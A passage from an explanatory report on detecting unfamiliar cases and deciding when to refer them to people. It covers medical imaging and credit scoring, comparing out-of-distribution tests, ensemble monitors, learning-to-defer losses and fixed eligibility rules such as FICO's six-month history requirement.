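The fine part is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct condition. The coarse part is the negative logarithm of the total probability given to the correct group, common or rare. If the model gives a rare training case 5% for its own condition and 60% for the rare group, the fine part is 3.00 and the coarse part is 0.51. The model can reduce the coarse part by moving probability to any rare condition, so it learns what separates rare conditions in general from common ones. The weight λ has to be small: 0.1 helped, but at 1 the classifier's accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%, from 75.6% without the coarse part.

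In the next table, the AUC measures how well each method's unfamiliarity score ranks cases of rare conditions above cases of common ones. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Outliers in training? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | No | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 |
| One "none of these" label | Yes | 0.756 |
| 68 rare labels, fine part only | Yes | 0.783 |
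| Hierarchical outlier detection | Yes | 0.794 |
| Best combination of five models | Yes | 0.830 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the baseline it was supposed to improve on. The team thought that some conditions had too few cases to reliably estimate the covariance matrix, which had 512 × 512 entries because the network had 512 features. Including a wider variety of outliers in training raised the AUC from 0.731 with 17 rare conditions to 0.774 with 34, and it was still rising slowly at 68.

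An AUC of 0.83 leaves many errors. When the threshold was set so that the best combination judged 95% of one group correctly, it misjudged 61.4% of the other. It did better on the most dangerous rare conditions, with an AUC of 0.892, though the test included only 64 such cases. The AUC for the two darkest skin types was 0.943, but it was calculated from 18 rare cases and 28 common ones.

The team also scored the mistakes, counting a wrong diagnosis as 1 and a needless abstention on a common condition as 0.5. The total was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare cases. That threshold would probably be too cautious for a clinic, because rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of the original collection.

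A recent method can still miss most near cases. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines image features at several scales and trains on artificially generated outliers. Its AUC was 0.733 on one collection of skin images, Skin40, and 0.857 on another, ISIC-4. At the usual 95% threshold, the method missed 74% of near cases on Skin40 and 56% on ISIC-4. The collections differ from Google's, so these figures do not show whether detection has improved since 2021. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) audits distance-based scores on skin images.

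### Scans that are not lung cancer

In radiology, *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes RF-Deep, a test for unfamiliar scans. It protects a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans, for example to plan radiotherapy. When a scan contains no lung tumour, the model often outlines something else that looks like one.

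RF-Deep uses these mistaken outlines. It takes several blocks of the scan around each supposed tumour and collects the features the outlining model computed for them. A random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, then estimates whether the scan is unfamiliar. The forest is trained on lung-cancer scans and a modest number of outliers. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025), a longer study by the same two researchers, reports that 20 scans of each kind were enough for an average AUC above 0.90.

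The false-positive rate reported for these tests is defined the opposite way from what a hospital might expect. A "positive" is a familiar scan, so a false positive is an unfamiliar scan that the test passes as familiar. The threshold is set so that 95% of familiar scans pass, which fixes the false alarms at 5% of familiar scans. A false-positive rate of 18% means that the test misses 18% of unfamiliar scans.

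By this measure, the method in the first study missed 18.3% of scans of patients with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, 27.7% of chest scans from a COVID-19 collection, and fewer than 1% of abdominal scans. The second study used a differently trained outlining model and more embolism scans. Its COVID-19 collection, also of 120 scans, is described as coming from patients who tested negative, so the "COVID-19" figures seem to concern other lung problems. The table shows the share of unfamiliar scans that each method missed in the second study.

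| Method | Embolism | COVID-negative chest | Kidney cancer | Healthy abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 38.4% | 49.3% | 23.3% | 34.3% |
| Energy | 39.9% | 43.0% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.1% | 58.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| RF-Deep | 15.2% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Mahalanobis distance was excellent on far cases but the worst of the four on near ones. RF-Deep used the same features, so most of its advantage on chest scans must come from training on outliers and from the forest's more flexible boundary.

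In these tests, though, RF-Deep had trained on other scans from the same collections. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left one collection out of training and then tested on it, the share of missed scans rose to 25.7% for embolism and 43.2% for the COVID-negative patients, while abdominal scans remained easy to detect. On two further collections that played no part in training, RF-Deep missed 25.9% of patients with active COVID-19 and 9.8% of patients with breast cancer. It was particularly weak on small outlines. When the forests had no information about which kind of outlier to expect, they missed 69% of the embolism scans with the smallest supposed tumours.

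### What the flags are worth

Whether a miss rate of 18% is good enough depends on how common unfamiliar scans are. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, 200 of them unfamiliar, and uses a test that passes 95% of familiar scans and misses 18% of unfamiliar ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 654 | 9,346 | 10,000 |

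Only 164 of the 654 flags, or one in four, are correct. The test still reduces unfamiliar scans from 2% to 0.4% of those the model handles alone. But a radiologist has to look at four flagged scans for each unfamiliar one, and may start to dismiss the flags after a few weeks of mostly false alarms.

Even if the detector caught all 200 unfamiliar scans, the 490 false flags would remain and only 29% of flags would be correct. There are so many false flags because the threshold rejects 5% of familiar scans, which far outnumber unfamiliar ones. Letting 99% of familiar scans through would cut the false flags to 98, but the test would miss more than 36 of the unfamiliar scans. How many more depends on how much the two groups overlap.

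A larger share of flags are correct where unfamiliar cases are more common. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases were unfamiliar, about the share of rare conditions in Google's collection, the same test would raise 1,640 correct flags and 400 false ones. But tests for rare skin conditions miss far more of them than the 18% of unfamiliar cases missed in this example.

### A panel of models

Most of these methods need access to a model's features or raw scores, which makers of commercial software rarely provide. A Stanford group has built a monitor that needs only the software's final output. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

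The monitor uses five other networks, each with a different architecture, trained to do the same job as the product. For each new scan, it counts how many of the five agree with the product. When the product reports bleeding, agreement from all five raises the radiologist's confidence, agreement from three or four leaves it unchanged, and agreement from two or fewer lowers it and calls for a closer look. When the product reports no bleeding, the monitor gives the warning only if none of the five agrees.

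The team ran the monitor on 2,919 head scans, 45% of them with bleeding.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 8.5% of the scans with full agreement and on 35% of the others, so agreement helps predict whether the product is right. But nearly a quarter of its errors (138) occurred despite full agreement. Most of these involved very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it, such as a calcification. In such cases, the monitor would give a radiologist false reassurance.

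Fang and colleagues also compared the accuracy gained from reviewing low-confidence scans with the rate of false alarms, assuming that radiologists corrected every error they reviewed. They adjusted the share of scans with bleeding to match different parts of the hospital.

| Share of scans with bleeding | Product reports bleeding: accuracy gain / false alarms | Product reports none: accuracy gain / false alarms |
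|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

How much the monitor helps depends on the product's accuracy without it. When bleeding is rare, many of the product's positive reports are wrong, so a second look at them is very worthwhile. Its negative reports are nearly always right, and warnings about them mostly waste time, much as in the example of the 10,000 scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (May 2026), concludes that hospitals need to set thresholds for their own patients. It also reports that the monitor's performance varied by gender, age and race, probably because the training data represented some groups poorly.

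The monitor measures disagreement, which is related to unfamiliarity but not the same. The networks may disagree about a faint bleed even if their training data included similar ones. All six may also classify a condition absent from their training data as bleeding, in which case the monitor would find full agreement and pass the case. This shared error is more likely because the five networks were trained on the same public collection of scans.

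### Unfamiliar borrowers

Lenders have an especially clear reason to expect unfamiliar cases, because they see repayment only from people whose applications they approved. The records used to train a model therefore include few applicants of the kind the lender used to reject. *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (Chen, 2022) proposes a test for such applicants, using the Give Me Some Credit data.

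In the first stage, ten small neural networks, each trained from a different random starting point, estimate an applicant's probability of default. Their estimates should be nearly the same where training data is plentiful, but may differ where it is sparse. If the variance of the estimates exceeds 0.001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about three percentage points, the test marks the applicant as uncertain.

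To check this, Chen imitated a lender's past rejections. He used a first network to remove the 2.1% of training borrowers it predicted would default, then trained the ten networks on the rest. The test marked 5.4% of new borrowers as uncertain, including 96.2% of those the first network would have rejected, but these made up only about a third of the marked borrowers. The experiment also favoured the test, because the removed borrowers all had extreme values of the same few features that the ten networks relied on.

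The second stage is designed to reach a decision anyway, by assuming that default becomes more likely as missed payments accumulate. One borrower had been at least 90 days late 15 times, which is so rare that the ten networks gave conflicting estimates. The method looked for a similar but more ordinary borrower with fewer late payments. With 5 instead of 15, the networks gave consistent estimates of about a 61% chance of default. The real borrower should be at least as risky, so the lender can reject the application without a precise estimate.

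Another borrower had no late payments but had 58 open loans and credit lines, and 54 mortgages or other property loans. There is no simple rule for whether more mortgages make default more or less likely, so the method referred this case to a person. If the lender rejects anyone whose default probability is at least 10%, the second stage settles about 90% of uncertain cases and leaves 0.3% of all applicants for manual review. At a cut-off of 50%, it leaves 89% of the uncertain cases for manual review.

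The second stage calculates a minimum risk but never a maximum, so an unfamiliar applicant can receive an automatic rejection or a manual review, but not an automatic approval. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct, and the paper's list of features that raise the risk of default includes monthly income, presumably by mistake.

Chen's test is an experiment on public data, not an account of a lender's practice. The uncertainty ratings in LSP, the leasing system, depend on where a score falls in the ranking, not on whether the applicant resembles earlier ones. *DNN-GDITD* (2024) describes how a model working with tables of records can easily confuse members of a rare class with unfamiliar cases. Lending data poses this problem too. The rare class is usually the defaulters, so a test might mistake an ordinary bad risk for an unfamiliar case, or an unusual but reliable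 borrower for a likely defaulter.

### Unfamiliar does not always mean wrong

One objection is that these tests look for unfamiliar cases, when a hospital wants to stop wrong answers. A model can be right about a case unlike any in its training data. The borrower with 15 long delays was unfamiliar, for example, but rejection was not a difficult decision.

RF-Deep had a more worrying result. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan grouped their lung-cancer scans by the scanner setting used to turn raw X-ray measurements into an image, then trained the test with one group left out at a time. When they left out one group, the test flagged about 44% of its scans as unfamiliar. The outlining model was about as accurate on these scans as on the others, so nearly all of those flags would have wasted a radiologist's time. They attribute the result to other differences between the scans that happened to coincide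 with the settings, but a hospital that buys a new scanner may also change several things at once.

The objection is much stronger against flagging new equipment than against flagging new diseases. A classifier is certain to be wrong about a disease that is missing from its list, so unfamiliarity is then an excellent reason to abstain. If only the scanner or the patient's age is new, the model may still classify the case correctly, and the test cannot predict whether it will.

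Developers can also make a test less sensitive to irrelevant changes. RF-Deep examines the area around the supposed tumour for this reason, and trains on outliers that are likely to cause harm. When a hospital has reviewed enough flagged scans from a new machine and found the model's answers correct, it can add those scans to the familiar set. Until then, flagged answers need checking, although they may be correct. The test does not address ambiguous cases, so a clinic using it still needs a confidence threshold.

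### No test can cover every kind of novelty

The other objection is mathematical. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that a procedure that sees only familiar cases cannot, in general, learn to recognize unfamiliar ones. By learning, they mean that the procedure's error rate approaches the best achievable rate as it receives more familiar cases, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases that might occur.

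If familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap, a new disease might sometimes look exactly like eczema. The best rule for those images would then depend on how often the new disease occurs, and photographs of eczema contain no information about that.

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. Suppose the familiar lesions in the training data measure 3, 4 and 5 mm. A 3.5 mm lesion might be an ordinary one missing from the sample, or it might belong to a new disease whose lesions all measure 3.5 mm. More training data narrows the gaps between measurements, but a new disease could always fall in a remaining gap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this failure persists even under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary without limit between situations.

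They also showed that detection is possible when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Suppose every unfamiliar lesion differs in width from every familiar one by more than 0.2 mm. A test can then accept any lesion within 0.2 mm of one in the training data and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar lesion, because none lies that close to a familiar one. As the training data grows, the accepted ranges cover more of the familiar widths, and false flags become rare. If the familiar cases also lie within a range of limited size, then for any target error rate, some fixed number of training cases is enough.

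This fits the experiments well. Abdominal scans roughly meet the condition of a minimum distance from chest scans, and the feature-based tests caught nearly all of them. But a rare rash may be no further from eczema than two cases of eczema are from each other. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the paper by Zhen Fang and colleagues, likewise finds that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ in both subject and style, and advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

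The theorems rule out a guarantee, but a test can still be useful. A hospital that knows which cases commonly cause failures, such as misrouted scans or patients with embolism, can collect a few dozen examples, train the test on them and measure how many similar cases it misses. The hospital cannot measure this for a disease that nobody thought to include, and the miss rate could be high, since RF-Deep missed 43% of COVID-negative scans without prior examples. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan therefore recommend their test as one component of screening, not as a safety guarantee on its own.

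## The view that referral should depend on who receives the case

Confidence thresholds and tests for unfamiliar cases assess only the model, not the person who would take over. Supporters of learning to defer argue that a handover helps only if that person is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of classifying a lesion correctly and the only available dermatologist has a 50% chance. A hospital with a confidence threshold of 70% would refer the lesion. Over 100 such lesions, the dermatologist would get about 50 right, compared with 60 for the model, and the referrals would take up the dermatologist's time.

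A threshold can also leave the model with cases it should refer. If the model has a 90% chance of being right and the dermatologist, who can feel the lesion and ask how long it has been there, has a 97% chance, the patient is better off with the dermatologist.

| Model's chance of being right | Reader's chance of being right | Confidence threshold of 70% | Learned referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | Refer | Keep |
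| 60% | 80% | Refer | Refer |
| 90% | 85% | Keep | Keep |
| 90% | 97% | Keep | Refer |

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer". They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should then answer even when its confidence is low. They also proved that their method reduces to abstaining at a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

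### The loss that trains both parts

A system that learns to defer has two parts: a classifier, and a referral function that decides who answers. Madras and colleagues train both on the loss of the whole system. For one case, this is

L = (1 − s) × ℓ(model) + s × ℓ(person)

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not, and ℓ is the penalty for whoever answers, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer 60% and the person gives it 50%, their penalties are 0.51 and 0.69, so deferring would increase the loss. The developer can also add a fixed amount to the loss for each referral. The correct answer and the person's answer are known in training but not for a new patient, so the referral function has to predict from the image which penalty will be lower.

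Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining records of real decisions, so they trained other models to simulate the person and gave them information that the first model lacked. The data came from bail cases and health records. In one test, they made the simulated person unreliable on one group, either younger defendants or men, by flipping each answer about that group with a probability of 30%. The system learned to defer less often on that group and more often on the other. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone, even though the simulated person was less accurate than the model overall.

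Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from a simpler loss, which is 1 if whoever answers is wrong and 0 otherwise. The best rule for this loss is to defer when the person's chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. But a network can't learn directly from this loss, because a small change to the network's parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

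They treat "defer" as one more label. A classifier with three diagnoses gets a fourth output, and softmax divides the probability among all four. The loss for a training case is

L = −log p(correct label) − m × log p(defer)

where m is 1 if the person was right about that case and 0 if not. Training thus raises the probability of "defer" on the kinds of case that the person tends to get right.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training with this loss produces the best possible rule. If a is the person's chance of being right, the network's output for each label is that label's true probability divided by 1 + a, and its output for "defer" is a / (1 + a). In the opening example, suppose two labels have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a is 50%. The outputs are then 40% and 27% for the labels and 33% for "defer", so the system keeps the case. With a better reader, for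 whom a is 80%, the outputs are 33%, 22% and 44%, so the system defers.

### Why train the two parts together

A simpler method would train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, a reader diagnoses one of two groups of patients perfectly, and the classifier can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, the line is fitted to both groups and may do badly on both. If it is trained together with the referral function, the line can be fitted well to just the patients the reader won't handle.

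In 200 simulations of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing confidences, but only when the developers set the classifier to ignore every training case that the person got right. With less extreme settings, the two methods were equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, joint training also did better when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated person, the system was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for comparing confidences.

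### How joint training can weaken the classifier

A referral takes a dermatologist's time even when the diagnosis is right, so a hospital may want to add a fixed penalty c for each one. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022) that such a penalty damages the classifier. The worst outcome becomes a referral that ends in a wrong answer, which has a loss of 1 + c, compared with 1 for a wrong answer from the classifier. The joint loss rewards each option by how far its loss is below the worst one, so in these cases every wrong label gets a small reward of c.

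These rewards add up when there are many labels. On a case that the person always gets wrong, a label with true probability p receives an output of (p + c) / (1 + Kc), where K is the number of labels. Suppose a skin classifier has 26 labels, the charge c is 0.1 and the correct diagnosis has a true probability of 90%. The output for that diagnosis falls to 28%, while each of the other 25 labels rises from 0.4% to 2.9%. The correct label still leads, but by 25 points instead of 90, so a network trained on limited data can more easily confuse it with another.

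Adding readers has a similar effect even if referrals are free. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that the joint loss divides each label's probability by 1 plus the sum of the readers' chances of being right. A label with a true probability of 90% therefore gets 50% when there is one reader who is right 80% of the time, and 12% when there are eight such readers. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they added simulated specialists in different dog breeds. Each new specialist increased what the group knew, but the classifier got worse and eventually so did the system.

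Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) identify another problem in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. If six of eight readers are right about a training case, the joint loss gives it seven times its normal weight. Training then puts too much weight on easy cases where nearly everyone agrees, and too little on those where the choice of reader matters. Liu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding only one correct reader per case, the one the system already scores highest. But Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the scores of the other correct readers, so a specialist in a rare disease can lose referrals to a generalist who happened to score higher early in training. Their own design uses softmax for the diagnoses and a separate yes-or-no output for each reader. In their experiments, it was the only method that both remained stable as readers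 were added and beat the classifier alone on every real dataset.

Two-stage methods set the referral rule after training the classifier, so that the rule cannot degrade it. Narasimhan and colleagues propose training with no penalty for referral, then estimating how likely the model and the person are to err on each case. The system refers the case when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than a chosen penalty. If the model has a 40% chance of error and the person 10%, the system refers the case at a penalty of 5 percentage points but keeps it at 35. The hospital can change the penalty without retraining anything.

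In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023) start with a classifier trained in the ordinary way, freeze it, and train only the function that decides whether the classifier or one of the readers handles each case. This suits a hospital that has bought a finished product, or a developer whose model would take weeks to retrain. But a frozen classifier cannot specialize in the cases the readers find hard, which was the main reason for joint training.

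### Mammograms and glaucoma

Two earlier breast-screening systems differ in what their referral rules take into account. Christian Leibig and colleagues (2022) ran a simulation on past German mammograms in which the model decided the examinations it was confident about and a radiologist read the rest. This was close to ordinary selective prediction, since the model's confidence alone determined who read each examination. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, came closer to learning to defer. It used past cases with a model's score, a clinician's opinion and the final diagnosis to learn at which scores clinicians had been more reliable than the model.

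CoDoC needs only the score, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without access to the model's workings. But it makes the same referral decision for two patients with the same score, even if clinicians diagnose one patient's condition well and often miss the other's. The simplest version of Madras and colleagues' method also used thresholds on the score, and it could not adapt to a person who was reliable on one group and unreliable on another.

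Both studies were retrospective. The Swedish MASAI trial routed mammograms in a working screening programme, but it used a fixed cut-off on the cancer score. It is therefore evidence for sharing work between software and radiologists, but not for predicting which of them will be right.

*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a referral system for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Zhan froze a classifier trained on one collection of retinal photographs, then trained a router to decide whether to refer each photograph and to which of 12 human graders. The router uses the classifier's confidence, a score for how unfamiliar the image is, the image quality and the shape of the optic nerve head. It can choose only graders who are available for that case. The test used 899 photographs from three collections, and the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

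| | Classifier alone | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs referred | 0% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 96.0% |
| Glaucoma cases missed, out of 133 | 9 | 15 |
| False alarms, out of 766 without glaucoma | 211 | 21 |

The router removed nine-tenths of the false alarms but missed six more cases of glaucoma. Zhan's measure of clinical loss fell from 0.372 to 0.068, but those figures imply a loss of 2 for a missed case and 1.5 for a false alarm, which weights the two almost equally. On diagnostic errors alone, the classifier alone would be better only if a missed case were more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Five other deferral methods were between 92.5% and 94.9% accurate, so most of the gain came from involving graders at all.

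On ORIGA, a collection of photographs that the classifier had not trained on, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 92.6%, but the router referred 80% of the photographs. The graders' answers were also estimates, because ORIGA contains no decisions by human graders. The study therefore shows that the router can detect when this classifier is failing, but not how well real graders would do on the photographs it refers to them.

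### Readers whose accuracy changes

Most of these methods assume that a reader is equally accurate all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A referral rule based on their early-morning accuracy could therefore be wrong by late morning.

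Their referral function keeps a record of whether the reader was right on each referred case, and combines it with patterns learned in training, such as a decline in accuracy before lunch. When the reader tires, the system leaves more cases to the model. They also tested a simpler version with a separate referral rule for each point in the day.

The main medical test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose fatigue pattern came from a study of trainee radiologists over a working week. The researchers exaggerated the pattern to make differences between the methods easier to see. The average AUC of the whole system rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 for general patients and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for emergency patients. Because of the exaggeration, the gains in a real department could well be smaller.

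Feedback on the reader's recent answers mattered less than the daily pattern. In tests on ordinary photographs, withholding all feedback reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for medicine, where a biopsy result may take days and an interval cancer may take years to appear. Feedback was more useful when the simulated reader departed from the usual pattern, but a hospital would often receive it too late. A system that has almost stopped referring cases to a tired reader also gets little evidence that the reader has recovered.

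Such a system has to keep a running record of each clinician's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to monitor staff, and recommend using them only for referral decisions. They did not test the method with practising clinicians.

### Limited time and unequal errors

If a referral function sends each case to the most accurate grader, the best grader overall may receive nearly all of them. In Zhan's comparison, one method sent 88% of its referrals to a single grader. Zhan's router sent 25% to its busiest grader, because its training penalizes uneven workloads. The router can also limit the total share of cases it refers. In repeated runs, accuracy averaged 89.7% when the limit was 25% of cases, 94.2% at 40% and 94.7% at 70%. A clinic with few graders could therefore set the limit at about 40% and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy compared with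 a 70% limit.

*DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar penalty in a system that refers parts of a medical scan. The system favours connected regions over scattered pixels, which partly answers Maganti's worry that reviewing isolated pixels would be impractical. The paper reports better outlines of organs and lesions, though the human contributions were synthetic or came from existing annotations.

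Learned referral can also affect how errors are distributed across groups. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is more biased against a group than the model is, the system should refer fewer of that group's cases. In their simulations, adapting to the doctor in this way balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary abstention did.

However, combining a model with a fair person does not guarantee a fair result. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag abusive posts on Twitter, and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged posts in African-American English than other posts. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated fair reader, but 44.9 points for a rule that chose between the two by comparing their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag's own joint method did not do significantly better than that rule. A hospital that has checked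 its software and its doctors separately would still need to check the two together.

In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each patient group, along with a function that weighs these models against a clinician's opinion. The system uses sex, age or race in training but does not need them for a new patient, who may not have disclosed them. On several public collections of medical images, it balanced accuracy, fairness and clinician workload better than methods that deal with these separately.

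### Records of rare cases

Learning to defer depends on records of what people decided and whether they were right. These records are scarcest for rare diseases, the cases where a hospital most needs to know whether a dermatologist would be more accurate than the model. If a dermatologist has been right on 8 of 10 past cases of a rare tumour, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. If the model is 60% likely to be right, the hospital cannot tell from these records who should decide.

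Madras and colleagues mention loan approvals as a use for automated decisions but did not test their method on them. To learn when manual underwriting, in which a person examines the full application, beats a credit score, a lender would need to know how often underwriters are right. This is hard to measure because no one knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose an underwriter approves 60 of 100 applicants with thin files, and 54 of those 60 repay. The underwriter may have been right about as few as 54 of the 100 or as many as 94, depending on how the 40 rejected applicants would have done, so the lender cannot tell whether a model that was right about 70 is better or worse.

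When records are merely scarce, one of the two main replies is to pool decisions from many people, which Madras and colleagues suggest because people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling gives more data on each disease but loses the differences between individual readers, which matter when a hospital is choosing among them.

Mozannar and Sontag instead estimate the missing records. They had 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels but no human answers, and about 5,000 more with both. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when a person would be wrong, used its predictions to fill in the larger set, and then trained the full system on both sets. That system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a system that compared confidences and 95.2% for the simulated person alone. It referred 48% of the photographs, more than twice as many as the system that compared confidences.

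This is a good answer for familiar cases. The 5,000 photographs covered ten classes, with about 500 in each, so the model that predicted human errors had plenty of examples of each kind. But in Google's skin collection, some rare conditions had only one case. If a disease is missing from the records, a prediction of how well a dermatologist would diagnose it may be as unreliable as the classifier's diagnosis, because both concern an unfamiliar case.

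Even where records exist, people's mistakes may be too irregular for a model to learn. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies small models that pass hard cases to larger ones, and notes that learned referral may do no better than a confidence threshold when the second model's performance is hard to predict. The same should apply when people receive the cases. For a disease that neither the model nor the records cover, the referral function may then rely on the classifier's confidence, which can be high for the wrong reasons.

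Learned referral therefore suits common but ambiguous cases, for which a hospital has many past decisions and the eventual diagnoses. Unfamiliar cases also require a separate test. Zhan's router takes a score for unfamiliar images as one of its inputs, but it learned how to use that score from past photographs, so it could still assign a new kind of case to the model. A hospital could avoid this by letting the separate test override the router and send every flagged case to a person, even without evidence that the person would do better than the model.

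## The view that limits should be fixed in advance

Confidence thresholds, tests for unfamiliar cases and learned referral all depend on a calculation about each new case, and that calculation can fail on the cases it should catch. A much simpler method is an eligibility rule, a fixed rule applied before the model runs that limits which cases the model may assess. For example, a hospital might bar a skin classifier from assessing lesions on the soles of the feet, and a credit-scoring company might refuse to score anyone with less than six months of credit history.

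A rule that excludes certain cases in advance works regardless of how confident the model would have been. A classifier might give a lesion on the sole of the foot a 95% probability of being benign, but if the rule excludes soles, it never receives the photograph. The rule also doesn't require example outliers, as the best tests for unfamiliar scans do, or records of how often each clinician is right, as learned referral does.

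People outside the company can inspect a rule too. A loan applicant can work out whether six months have passed since their first account opened, but cannot check a distance in a network's feature space. An auditor can count the cases excluded under each rule and find out whether staff followed the rules. A rule also excludes the same cases after the developer retrains the model, whereas a confidence threshold of 90% may let through different ones.

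Limits are hard to fix in advance because someone has to already know which features of a case make the model unreliable, and those features have to be visible before the model runs. Setting them is easiest when the feature is a date.

### Six months of credit history

FICO calculates a score only if a person's credit file shows at least six months of credit history and includes data reported within the past six months. Someone who opened a first credit card three months ago gets no score, but can get one after another three months of reported payments. Someone who repaid loans for 25 years and then stopped borrowing also has no score once the file becomes "stale", the industry's term for a file that has gone six months without an update.

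In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) used a commercial scoring model with fairly strict criteria to count the American adults whom such rules leave without a score.

| Share of US adults | December 2010, original estimate | December 2010, corrected | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score: stale | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
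| Record without a score: too little information | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

In December 2020, about 225 million of 258 million adults (87.5%) had a scored credit record, about 25 million (9.8%) had an unscored one and about 7 million (2.7%) had none.

The original estimate for 2010 came from a widely cited 2015 CFPB report. Its data left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the report counted them as having no record. The correction roughly halved the number of adults without a record and raised the number with an unscored one. This matters for the debate about eligibility rules because a model has no data on a person without a record, but another company might be willing to use the history in an unscored one. The CFPB therefore calls these records "unscored" rather than "unscorable".

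### The dispute over looser criteria

The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, own VantageScore, FICO's main competitor. Its models can score people about a month after they open a first account, and can score files that have not been updated for more than six months. The company says it can score about 33 million more adults than conventional models. That is more than the 25 million unscored adults in Kambara and Luce's estimate, so the two must be counting differently. One possible reason is that Kambara and Luce removed suspected fragments, which are records holding part of the history of someone who also has a main file.

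The argument for looser criteria is that an old file still contains evidence. A record of twenty-five years of repaid loans probably helps predict whether a person would repay the next one, even if the last payment was four years ago. VantageScore used machine learning to build the part of version 4.0 that scores dormant files. The model also uses trended data, which show how a person's balances have changed over time. In *How a credit veteran wants brokers to think about VantageScore 4.0*, Sexton (2026) reports that the veteran, Ali Ault, thinks trended data and thin files change who gains under the new model.

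FICO replies that sparse or old data predict repayment poorly. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers* gives figures for people who have debts in collection or adverse public records but no account history. A score built for them had a Gini index of 0.147, compared with 0.600 to 0.800 for people with ordinary files. The Gini index is another way to express the AUC:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

An index of 0.147 therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.57, barely better than ranking people at random, and an index of 0.600 to 0.800 corresponds to an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

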